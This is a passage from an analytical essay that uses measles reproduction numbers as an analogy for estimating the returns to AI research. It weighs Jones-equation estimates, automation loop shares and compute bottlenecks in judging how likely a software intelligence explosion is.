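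Even this estimate assumes that R stayed constant. About 48 cases appeared in the two weeks after the last of the 40. If these were the next generation, R was 1.2 at first and then 0.47. The uncertainty was too large for Blumberg and colleagues to tell whether R had really changed.

They also calculated how often an outbreak of this size should occur, counting all 147 US cases. With the earlier national estimate for R of 0.52, they expected one about every 14,200 years. With an R of 0.60 and more superspreading, both still within the error ranges, they expected one every 140 years. Small errors in the estimates therefore greatly change the expected frequency of extreme outbreaks, even when R is well below one.

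### The return of measles in 2025 and 2026

Measles still appeared to be under control in early 2024. *Measles — United States, January 1, 2020–March 28, 2024* reports 338 cases in 92 chains, which implies an R of 0.73. The next epidemic began in Texas in January 2025 with two imported cases. *Will the USA lose its measles elimination status?* (2026), a letter in The Lancet, reports that the epidemic had reached 45 states by February 2026.

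The letter's daily estimates of R, based on the states' case counts, were above one on 285 of the 376 days studied, according to CIDRAP's *US ‘highly likely’ to lose measles elimination status this fall, analysis warns* (2026). The imported share could not have shown this, because the formula would have given an R of 0.999 even if the two imported cases had led to all 2,288 cases recorded in 2025.

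On 17 November 2026 the Pan American Health Organization withdrew the country's elimination status, along with Mexico's and Bolivia's. Contagion Live's *It's Official* (2026) reports that the organization's expert commission found that endemic transmission had been re-established in all three. The official test is whether one chain of transmission has lasted at least twelve months. This is not quite the same as whether R is above one, because a chain can last a year with R fluctuating around one, as the New York outbreaks nearly did.

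Here the number of cases also grew. EconoTimes' *U.S. Loses Measles Elimination Status After Transmission Exceeds a Year* (2026) reports 5,412 cases for 2026 up to 12 November. The average rose from about 6 cases a day in 2025 to 17 a day in 2026. With about 11 days between a case and the cases it causes, steady growth at that pace requires an R of only about 1.03. This is a rough average, because measles spreads quickly in communities with little vaccination and usually dies out elsewhere, and imported infections also added cases.

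## Returns to AI research and the estimates of them

Rising infections show that R is above one, but improving software does not show that r is, because AI companies have also kept hiring researchers. Economists therefore estimate r by comparing how fast software improves with how fast research effort grows. Most use an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth.

### The Jones equation

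In this section, R means research input, such as the number of researchers at work, and not the reproduction number. If A is software efficiency, then

rate of change of A = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β).

The constant δ sets the overall pace. The duplication parameter λ determines how much extra researchers help. If λ is 0.5, doubling their number makes progress only 41 per cent faster, because some of them repeat one another's work. The effect of β, the idea-difficulty parameter, is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of software:

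g = δ·R^λ/A^β.

If β is 0.5 and the staff stays the same size, each doubling of software efficiency lowers the growth rate by 29 per cent. According to *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of ways to fit this equation, economists have since applied it to computer chips, farming and medicine.

Now suppose that research input and software have both been growing at steady rates. For g to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast. R^λ grows λ times as fast as R, and A^β grows β times as fast as A, so

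λ × growth rate of research input = β × growth rate of software.

Software therefore grows λ/β times as fast as research input, and this ratio is r. With steady growth, cumulative research effort and current research input grow at the same rate, so this agrees with the earlier definition of r, which used cumulative effort.

To derive the threshold at one, Chan and colleagues suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, which makes R proportional to A. Substituting this into the equation makes g proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), which is more than one if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above one.

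The ratio r determines whether progress speeds up, and the difference λ − β determines how sharply. Chan and colleagues use values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, averaged over three fields of AI, and calculate that each doubling would take about 76 per cent as long as the last. A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, when duplicated work should keep the figure at two or less. Halving both parameters leaves r at 1.39, but each doubling then takes 87 per cent as long as the last. The available data constrain the ratio better than they constrain either parameter.

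### Another number called r

Ord uses the letter r for something else. When AI does all the research, the Jones equation simplifies to

rate of change of A = k·A^(1+λ−β),

where k is a constant, and Ord's r is the exponent, 1 + λ − β. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses γ for the same exponent. Both numbers pass one when λ equals β, but elsewhere they usually differ.

| λ | β | r = λ/β | Ord's exponent | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
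|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 7% longer |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | The same |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 7% shorter |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 1.1 | 7% shorter |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 1.3 | 19% shorter |

An exponent of 1.1 can correspond to an r of 1.2 or 2, so nobody can convert one into the other without knowing β.

Cunningham and colleagues also use a threshold of one, but they apply it to the percentage by which the rate of progress rises when A rises by one per cent. That percentage is 1 − β if the human staff stays fixed and AI contributes nothing. They cite studies that put the percentage below one for AI software. A value below one means only that ideas get harder to find, so r can still be above one.

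### Estimating r from two growth rates

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research input. Tadepalli puts software efficiency growth at 0.92 a year and research input growth at 0.86, which gives an r of 1.07. These are continuous rates, on which 0.69 means one doubling a year, so software efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research input 2.4-fold. The input figure is based on staff numbers at OpenAI and other leading AI companies since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The efficiency figure pools four estimates that disagree widely.

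Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with efficiency growth mostly between 0.42 and 2.02 and input growth between 0.64 and 1.15. The middle 95 per cent of results for r ran from 0.45 to 2.52, and 56 per cent of all results were above one. The central estimate is so close to the threshold of one that a 10 per cent error in either growth rate could put r on the wrong side of it.

The division gives the correct r only if both growth rates have been steady for some time. If a company has recently begun to hire faster, software progress will still be speeding up in response, and the ratio will understate r. Both rates should also cover the same period, and Tadepalli acknowledges that they don't. The staff figures mostly start in late 2022, while the main efficiency figure covers April 2024 to November 2025.

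### The published estimates

Computer chess has the best data. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, test proposed changes and estimate how much each improvement strengthens its play. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* converts these gains into the extra computing time that would have strengthened play by the same amount, and uses the number of tests to measure research input. It estimates r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which is just over one standard error below the threshold of 1.

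They also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and error), linear programming, and programs that check whether a list of logical conditions can all hold at once. In each field they knew only the average rate of improvement over several years, and they measured input by the number of people who had published relevant papers. They began with a broad range of plausible parameter values and updated it using that rate. The median r was above one in all four fields, but none of the results ruled out a value below one.

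Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published newer estimates in 2025, using the same method for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimate for language models, the field closest to today's leading AI systems, is 1.89. Its 90 per cent range, 1.07 to 3.21, is the only one of the three that lies entirely above one.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson drew on several of these fields in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and made a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The median family of algorithms became 28 per cent more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by around 7 per cent a year. From this they estimated an r of about 4, which they advise taking with "an especially large grain of salt". Nearly half of the algorithm families in the underlying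 study hardly improved, so their r would be close to zero.

Eth and Davidson then adjusted for what the data leave out. Improvements made after a model's main training might raise r by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities might plausibly double it again, so their best guess was 1 to 4. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 to hold computing power fixed, since it had been growing during the historical progress. Each adjustment is a judgement, and each could change r by more than most of the estimates differ from 1.

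In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, also from 2025, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, based on computer vision. They spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that a value between 0.5 and 1 is as likely as one between 1 and 2. The median is then 1.2, and the chance that r exceeds one is 58 per cent, close to the 60 per cent they give for AI progress accelerating. Lowering both ends of the range by a quarter would reduce the chance that r exceeds one to 45 per cent.

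| Source and field | Measure of research input | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, computer chess | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Epoch AI, linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.1 | |
| Epoch AI, computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Epoch AI, reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.6 | |
| Epoch AI, logical conditions | Authors of papers | 3.5 | |
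| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | Authors of papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson, fixed computing power | Several, with adjustments | | 0.5 to 2 |
| Davidson and Houlden, computer vision | Taken from earlier estimates | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli, leading AI companies | Company staff | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

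The ranges are not strictly comparable, because some cover 90 per cent of the probability, some cover 95 per cent, and others reflect a judgement of what is plausible. The estimates also share data, and three of them are based on computer vision, so the fact that several exceed one is weaker evidence than it seems.

The main disagreement is over which field should get the most weight. Epoch AI favors chess, where r is below one, because it has good data on how progress responded to effort over time, though chess is a narrow problem. Eth and Davidson give more weight to computer vision and language models, which resemble the systems that might automate research, though the data for language models are poor. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reviewed the earlier estimates and found them inconclusive.

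Returns vary too much across other technologies to settle the matter. Epoch AI cites an r of 0.32 for the whole American economy and got 0.25 when it repeated the calculation. Eth and Davidson cite about 7 for computer hardware. Those figures measure input as spending on equipment as well as people, so they should be higher than returns to researchers alone.

All the estimates describe returns over the range of software that people have already explored. Ord argues that returns may change as software improves, so a value above one is limited evidence that an explosion will follow, and a value below one is limited evidence that it won't. He recommends also checking whether returns have been rising or falling.

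### What researcher counts leave out

Ho and Whitfill are among the strongest critics of their own data. Counting only people who publish on language processing misses researchers in other fields whose ideas spread. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, relies on residual connections, which came largely from computer vision. But adding everyone who publishes on computer vision would overcount, since most of that work has nothing to do with language.

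Leaving some researchers out of the count affects the estimate of r only if their numbers have grown at a different rate from those of the researchers counted. Suppose that half of the useful ideas at AI companies come from outside, and that the number of outside researchers grows at 0.2 a year instead of 0.86. Total research input then grows at 0.53 a year, and Tadepalli's estimate of r rises from 1.07 to 1.7. Ho and Whitfill think the omission is likely to make estimates of r too low, because universities have probably added staff and computing power more slowly than AI companies.

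They also tried measuring research input directly at OpenAI, as a mixture of staff and computing power. From late 2022, staff grew at about 0.85 a year and computing power at about 1.3. They gave computing two-thirds of the weight because it took up roughly two-thirds of OpenAI's research budget, so research input grew at 1.15. Software efficiency grew at 1.1 a year, which gives an r of 0.96 for language models, compared with 1.89 when published papers are the measure of research input.

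Neither measure counts everyone who contributes. Much recent progress may come from better training data, as Anson Ho argues in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. AI companies spend billions of dollars on this data, and Surge AI, one supplier, had revenue of more than $1 billion. If the work of producing data has grown faster than research staff, estimates based on staff overstate the returns. The average quality of researchers may also have changed, and a headcount would not show this.

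### How fast software improves

The other half of the ratio is even less certain. Researchers usually measure software progress by the fall in training compute, the number of calculations needed to train a model to a given level of ability. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

One way to estimate software progress is to choose a level of ability, find models that reached it, and plot their training compute against their release dates. Few models qualify, so a single pair can distort the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would imply that software improves about 240 million-fold in a year.

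Another method is to fit an equation that predicts a model's ability from its training compute and release date. Ho and colleagues used this method, assuming that every company's software was equally good at any given time, which Ho now calls "clearly false". Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate might be as low as a ninth of their estimate.

The methods can disagree even within one paper. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues used three approaches and got rates of about 6-fold, 10-fold and 20-fold a year. The range around the 10-fold figure was 2-fold to 400-fold. Ho's own best guess, which includes progress in later stages of training, is about 10-fold, with an 80 per cent range of 2-fold to 50-fold.

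Estimates of training compute are another source of error, because outsiders often don't know how much compute a model used. If they overestimate it more for newer models than for older ones, they attribute some software progress to computing power, and their estimate of r is too low.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, gives a reason why r might instead be lower than the estimates. They trained old and new designs with different amounts of compute. With 10^15 calculations, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design. With thirty times as much compute, it was 26 times as efficient. They extended these trends to the largest models of 2023 and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency since 2012, or 2.2-fold a year. Changes that help more at larger scale produced all but a factor of 2.6 of that gain.

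Some measured software progress needed no new ideas, because a company that trained a larger transformer gained more from an invention it already had. Estimates of r count that gain as the work of researchers, although much of it came from more computing power, and it would stop if computing power stopped growing. However, Gundlach and colleagues ran small experiments and had to extrapolate the results by a factor of 100,000 to reach the largest models. They also did not test improvements in data or in later stages of training.

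The last column of this table gives each rate of progress divided by Tadepalli's figure for research input, to show how much r depends on this choice.

| Measure of software progress | Improvement per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, changes that help equally at any scale | 1.09-fold | 0.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all changes at the largest scale | 2.2-fold | 0.9 |
| Training compute for computer vision | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
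| Training compute for language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Cost of running models at a fixed score, without hardware gains | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6-fold | 2.1 |
| Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 2.7 |

These values of r are only illustrative, because some of the rates cover years when research staff grew more slowly. In Tadepalli's simulations, the rate of efficiency progress contributed more to the uncertainty about an explosion than all the other inputs combined.

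Most published estimates of r for language models assumed progress of about 3-fold a year. Ho points out that 10-fold progress would make a software intelligence explosion look much more likely. That rate would roughly double r, which depends on the logarithm of the yearly improvement. But he gives more weight to the share of progress that depends on scale, and considers an explosion less likely than he did before reviewing the evidence.

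Most of these studies measure how much computation it takes to train a model, but the theory needs the amount it takes to run one, because that determines how many automated researchers a stock of chips can support. Tadepalli's main source instead tracks the price of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, and removes the effect of better chips. The resulting estimate is that efficiency improves 3.2-fold a year, with a 90 per cent range of 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. It is based on a small number of models over about a year and a half, so Tadepalli combined it with estimates of training efficiency.

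### Capability has no natural unit

Efficiency can be measured in calculations or dollars, but there is no agreed unit for how capable an AI system is. Ord illustrates the problem with chess ratings. The Elo scale is logarithmic, and every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. Chess programs have gained a roughly constant number of Elo points a year, which people often describe as linear progress. Measured by the odds of winning, the same progress is exponential, because a program that gains 50 points a year improves its odds against a fixed opponent by 33 per cent every year.

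The choice of scale can therefore change whether progress appears to be slowing, even when both scales correctly describe the same games. If a program's rating rises from 1,000 to 1,050 and then to 1,100, the rating's growth rate falls from 5 to 4.8 per cent, while the odds grow by 33 per cent each time.

Changing the scale also changes r. Suppose r is 0.8 when A measures software, and a researcher switches to the square of A. Each doubling of A is now two doublings on the new scale, so r becomes 1.6, although nothing about AI has changed. The threshold r must exceed for progress to speed up also rises, from one to two, because a doubling on the new scale adds only 41 per cent to the number of automated researchers. The threshold is one only on a scale where doubling the measure doubles the research input.

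The cost of running a model at a fixed standard meets this condition, since halving the cost allows twice as many copies, but training efficiency may not. Greater training efficiency lets a company build a more capable model with the same chips, and Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows how many extra researchers that improvement is worth. They assume that doubling training efficiency is equivalent to doubling the workforce, which they call potentially questionable. If doubling training efficiency were equivalent to adding only 50 per cent more researchers, Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models would become 1.1 on the scale where the threshold is one. If it were equivalent to tripling the workforce, the estimate would be 3.0.

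Eth and Davidson count a new capability as a doubling of software if it adds as much to AI's intellectual output as a doubling of efficiency would. This definition lets r cover new capabilities as well as efficiency gains, but someone still has to measure how large an efficiency gain each capability is equivalent to.

### Copies and better researchers

Measuring research input by counting researchers assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that under the standard equation, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. A thousand students might test more ideas than Radford without any of them having the idea that mattered.

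If this objection is right, estimates of r could be too high or too low. Savings that only let a company run more copies of the same AI system would speed up research less than the equation predicts, so an estimate of r based on running costs would be too high. But making each system a better researcher could achieve something that no number of copies could. Chan and colleagues point out that capability gains would then add more to research input than their equation assumes, and the estimate of r would be too low.

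In response, Tadepalli models research as many separate tasks. More copies of an AI can speed up only the tasks AI can already do, and people must do some of the work until AI becomes more capable. Within each task, however, he still treats doing the work better as equivalent to doing it more cheaply.

A modeller can also avoid the objection by measuring improvements in small steps instead of comparing students with Radford directly. Suppose a slightly better team makes research 50% faster, and that tripling the number of people of the original standard would have done the same. The modeller can count that improvement as a tripling of the workforce, then repeat the step for each further improvement. After five steps the model contains 243 times as many researchers, which represents a 7.6-fold speed-up but does not imply that 243 ordinary teams could achieve it. The method's weakness is that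 it assumes every step has the same effect. Comparisons between people can test the first few steps, but the later ones, which matter most in an intelligence explosion, concern researchers better than any human.

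## How much of the AI research loop is closed: human work and computing power

The threshold of one for r assumes that AI systems do all the research and that nothing else limits them. In 2026 people still do part of the work at AI companies, and new ideas still need testing on scarce chips. A 1 per cent improvement in software therefore raises research input by less than 1 per cent. The loop share, a, is the fraction of the improvement that carries over to research input, so if research input rises by 0.3 per cent, a is 0.3.

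### Combining r and a

Suppose AI companies hire staff and buy chips at a steady pace, which would by itself make research input grow at a rate s. With feedback, research input grows at s + a·g, where g is the growth rate of software. In steady growth, the Jones equation makes g equal to r times the growth rate of research input, so

g = r × (s + a·g).

Solving for g gives

g = r·s/(1 − a·r).

Without feedback, a would be zero and software would grow at r·s. Feedback multiplies this long-run growth by 1/(1 − a·r), which is the gain formula from climate science with

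f = a·r.

This is an illustration derived here from the Jones equation, and it holds only while a and r stay constant.

If r is 1.2 and hiring and chip purchases make research input grow at a continuous rate of 0.5 a year, software would become 1.8 times as efficient each year without feedback. With a at one-third, f is 0.4, the gain is 1.67 and software becomes 2.7 times as efficient each year. With a at 0.6, f is 0.72, the gain is 3.6 and software becomes 8.5 times as efficient each year. When a reaches 0.83, f reaches one and growth no longer settles at a steady rate.

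| Loop share a | Gain if r = 0.8 | Gain if r = 1.2 | Gain if r = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.6 | 1.9 | 3.6 | runaway |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 25 | runaway |
| 1 | 5 | runaway | runaway |

In the climate, a constant forcing leads to a constant temperature, whereas constant growth in staff and chips leads to a constant growth rate of software. If companies stopped expanding while f was below one, progress would gradually slow. The growth rate of staff and chips, s, does not appear in f, so a company that doubles s doubles its software growth rate without coming any closer to runaway.

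Cunningham and colleagues also multiply r by a, but they express a as the effect of AI capabilities on research effort times the effect of software efficiency on capabilities. They measure capabilities on an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. On their figures, runaway requires each extra point on the index to raise research productivity by 15 per cent. Speed-ups that engineers have reported since coding agents came out suggest about 9 per cent per point. Dividing 9 by 15 gives an f of 0.6 and a gain of 2.5, although the 9 per cent is rough and has been rising.

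### Why the loop share changes

Suppose AI systems do as much research as 500 people, alongside a human staff of 1,000, and that either kind of researcher can replace the other. Making the software 1 per cent more efficient adds the work of 5 people to a total of 1,500, an increase of one-third of 1 per cent, so a is one-third. If the software then becomes four times as efficient, AI does the work of 2,000 people out of 3,000, and a is two-thirds. The value of a approaches one as the AI workforce becomes much larger than the human one.

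AI systems are taking over research tasks quickly. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, the share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. But this share of tasks is not the same as *a*. If the other 74 per cent takes as long as before and must be done in sequence, finishing the first 26 per cent instantly makes the whole project only 1.35 times as fast, and further improvements in AI will not speed it up until AI can do more of the tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that the company's AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people.

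The loop share can also fall as software improves. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two parts, where AI helps to improve only one. If each part uses half the computing power, making the AI-improved part ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed to 55 per cent, so the whole process becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that part needed no computing power, the whole process would be only twice as efficient. At the start, a 1 per cent improvement in the part raises overall efficiency by 0.5 per cent, but after the tenfold improvement it adds only 0.09 per cent.

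Some parts also have limited room for improvement. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which f exceeds one for a time, speeding up progress, then falls below one as the easy parts run out.

### The cost of experiments

AI research uses both researchers and experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took up 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and the final training of its products only 10 per cent. If the number of AI researchers doubles but the number of chips for experiments stays the same, research input less than doubles.

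Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated the size of this effect from companies' spending. A company would presumably move money from staff to chips if that produced more research, so economists infer that an input's share of spending is roughly the percentage by which output rises when the company uses 1 per cent more of it. Ho and Whitfill put the share for chips at two-thirds, the middle of a range from 59 to 75 per cent, which leaves one-third for researchers. Even if AI did all the researchers' work, a would be only one-third.

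This cuts the feedback to a third of r. For language models, the central estimate falls from 1.89 to 0.63, so amplification is bounded, with a gain of 2.7. For computer vision, it falls from 1.26 to 0.42. Even the top of the range for language models falls from 3.21 to 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1.

By the same reasoning, one could estimate *a* today, while people still do part of the work, as the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on this share and list it among the figures AI companies should publish.

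Ho and Whitfill's calculation assumes that the shares stay fixed however abundant AI researchers become, which economists call the Cobb–Douglas case. Doubling the number of researchers then always raises research output by the same percentage, however many there already are. In practice, experiments could become a tighter bottleneck as researchers multiply, or AI researchers could learn to manage with fewer experiments.

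### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If chips become 1 per cent cheaper relative to staff, companies use about σ per cent more computing power per researcher. When σ is above one, the inputs are substitutes, and the share of the budget spent on an input grows as it becomes relatively cheaper. When σ is below one, they are complements, and that share shrinks. Cobb–Douglas is the case where σ equals one.

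In a software intelligence explosion, research labour becomes abundant. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what an explosion requires for each range of σ, assuming AI can do everything human researchers do and the number of chips is fixed. Their conditions are equivalent to the following values of a.

| Elasticity σ | Where a ends up | What an explosion requires |
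|---|---|---|
| Above one | One | r above 1 |
| Exactly one | Labour's share of spending, such as 1/3 | r above 3, if the share is 1/3 |
| Below one | Zero | Ideas that become easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu consider the requirement in the last row fairly implausible because, if it were met, a fixed staff of human researchers could produce an explosion without help from AI.

If σ is below one, research has a maximum speed, even with an unlimited number of highly capable AI researchers. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates this maximum by assuming that labour and chips matter equally today. The last column repeats the calculation with chips weighted at two-thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimate.

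| Elasticity σ | Maximum speed, chips weighted 1/2 | Maximum speed, chips weighted 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's | 1.5 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times | 3 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 8 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times | 58 times |
| 1 | No maximum | No maximum |

Studies of other industries mostly find a σ between 0.45 and 0.87. Epoch AI applied a value of 0.7 from American manufacturing to AI research and argued that a software explosion would end before efficiency improved tenfold.

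The gains from adding research labour shrink well before research reaches its maximum speed. With a σ of 0.83 and equal weights, a hundred times as much labour makes research 6 times as fast, compared with 10 times in the Cobb–Douglas case. By then a has fallen from 0.5 to 0.28, so further acceleration would require an r above 3.5. With a million times as much labour, research is 24 times as fast instead of 1,000 times, and a is 0.06.

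### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of σ for leading AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations of wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and training compute at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. They then examined how research compute per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

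The ratio of computing power to labour rose faster than the relative price of computing power fell. The estimated elasticity of substitution between the two, σ, was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes them strong substitutes. On this estimate, the need for computing power to run experiments would not prevent an explosion, which would depend on whether r was above one.

The price of a full-scale experiment may be more relevant than the price of a calculation, because testing whether an idea works at full scale takes more calculations as AI models grow. If computing becomes ten times cheaper while the largest models need a hundred times as much of it, a full-scale experiment becomes ten times as expensive. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis, replacing raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford. They estimated σ at −0.10,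 with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

The data are not good enough to choose between the two. Companies rarely disclose how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the estimate based on near-frontier experiments, because it means the number of experiments a company can run never changes in the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

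The estimate based on raw computing power is also less secure than its standard error suggests. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently, it fell to 0.89. They describe all their checks as giving similar results, but whether σ is above or below one matters for an explosion. A σ of 0.89 would impose a maximum speed, though with equal weights it would be about 300 times today's.

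### Replies to the bottleneck argument

The most important reply to the bottleneck argument is that if better software makes training twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Labour and experiments then both grow at the same rate as software, so *a* returns to one and σ no longer matters. Forethought argues that this removes the argument's basis, the assumption that an essential input is fixed.

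Better software doesn't let a company run more useful experiments if those experiments are close in size to the largest training runs. A company that devotes as much computing power to research as to its largest training run can run one full-scale experiment. Better software gets more out of both the experiment and the training run, so the company can still run only one.

Forethought gives two replies to the objection that limited computing power for experiments would hold back software progress. First, researchers may be able to predict large-scale results from much smaller experiments. Second, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips over the past decade, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen sharply. If these experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, but it did not.

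The historical point is suggestive, but research staff and total computing power were also growing, which could have hidden a tightening bottleneck. The comparison by Hans Gundlach and colleagues gives some evidence on how well small experiments predict large-scale results. In its smallest test, the transformer correctly came out ahead, but by much less than at larger scale. An idea that helps only at large scale would have failed such a test. Chan and colleagues consider the question open, noting that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments and might learn to do so better.

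Forethought also doubts that estimates from other industries apply to AI. Those estimates mostly come from settings where the ratio of labour to equipment varied about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply research labour by many orders of magnitude. They also measure only the effect of adding workers, but an intelligence explosion would make the workers smarter and faster too. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher. These are guesses from a very small sample, but they suggest that ability matters a great deal even when the number of chips is fixed.

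Forethought's final argument infers σ from the maximum speed AI progress could reach. Unlimited AI researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every piece of code. Forethought therefore considers a maximum below ten times today's speed implausible, and one below thirty times fairly implausible. This would put σ between about 0.83 and 1, so experiments would hold back an explosion mainly in its later stages. The argument relies on intuition about a situation nobody has seen, and Forethought concedes that a sceptic could accept a lower maximum.

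After weighing these points, Forethought tentatively put the chance of a software explosion at 10 to 40 per cent. It defined an explosion as effective training compute (computing power combined with software efficiency) growing 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware.

Ho and Whitfill suggest a direct test of the bottleneck, in which a company could give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much each group improved the software. This would isolate the effect of experiment compute from the effects of hiring, although the result might not hold for AI systems doing the research or for much larger models.

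### Two conditions for an explosion

Human work can also limit the loop. In Tadepalli's task-based model, greater AI capability adds to the tasks AI can do, and greater efficiency lets the same chips do more work on those tasks. An explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough.

With efficiency gains alone, the tasks that only people can do eventually limit total research. In the model, tasks are complements, with a central σ of 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, unlimited AI labour makes total research at most about 6 times what the human staff could do alone. If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times. Efficiency gains bring research closer to this limit but cannot raise it.

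If AI only becomes more capable, it can do more kinds of tasks, but the supply of AI labour doesn't grow. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 10,000 more. However many tasks its AI learns, the company can never do more research than 11,000 people could. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows.

Tadepalli calculates a return for each effect, and both have to exceed one. The efficiency return is his estimate of r, 1.07. The capability return is how many times the limit set by human tasks doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do, so he estimates the capability return from time horizons measured by METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes in half its attempts.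 Since 2023 the longest time horizon of any model has doubled every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software.

To turn time horizons into tasks, he needs to know how much research work consists of long tasks, so he fitted a curve to the completion times of METR's test tasks. On this curve, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the remaining human-only work, measured in hours. The resulting capability return is 3.45, with a 95 per cent range of 0.60 to 8.22.

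The curve behind this estimate is based on only 15 tasks, all of which took people more than four hours. If all tasks longer than one hour are included, the share that AI takes over with each doubling falls to about 30 per cent, and the capability return falls to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which real research often lacks.

Tadepalli's simulations, which varied all the uncertain inputs at once, produced an explosion in 49 per cent of cases.

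| | Efficiency return above one | Efficiency return below one |
|---|---|---|
| Capability return above one | 49% | 37% |
| Capability return below one | 7% | 7% |

The 49 per cent figure reflects the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, so he warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of simulations. Explosions occurred in 85 per cent of the simulations in the fifth with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of those in the slowest fifth. At the central estimates, reducing the efficiency return by about 6 per cent would be enough to prevent an explosion.

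In the long run, the lower of the two returns acts as f. If the capability return is higher, as in the central estimates, AI takes over tasks fast enough for a to approach one, and f is the efficiency return, 1.07. If the capability return is lower, human tasks keep a below one, and f is the capability return. In this model, an explosion can occur without research ever becoming fully automated, provided the human share keeps shrinking quickly enough.

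The model leaves out the compute used for experiments and counts only the chips that run AI researchers. If experiments reduced the efficiency return threefold, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, the return would fall from 1.07 to 0.36, and even the top of its 95 per cent range would fall from 2.52 to 0.84. Tadepalli names experiments as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks and describes the model as a theory of AI labour alone.

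The model also leaves out how an explosion could become more likely if AI became better than any person at choosing which ideas to pursue. The model treats this only as doing an existing task more efficiently. Some forecasters expect such judgement to be a main cause of an explosion, partly because fewer experiments would fail.

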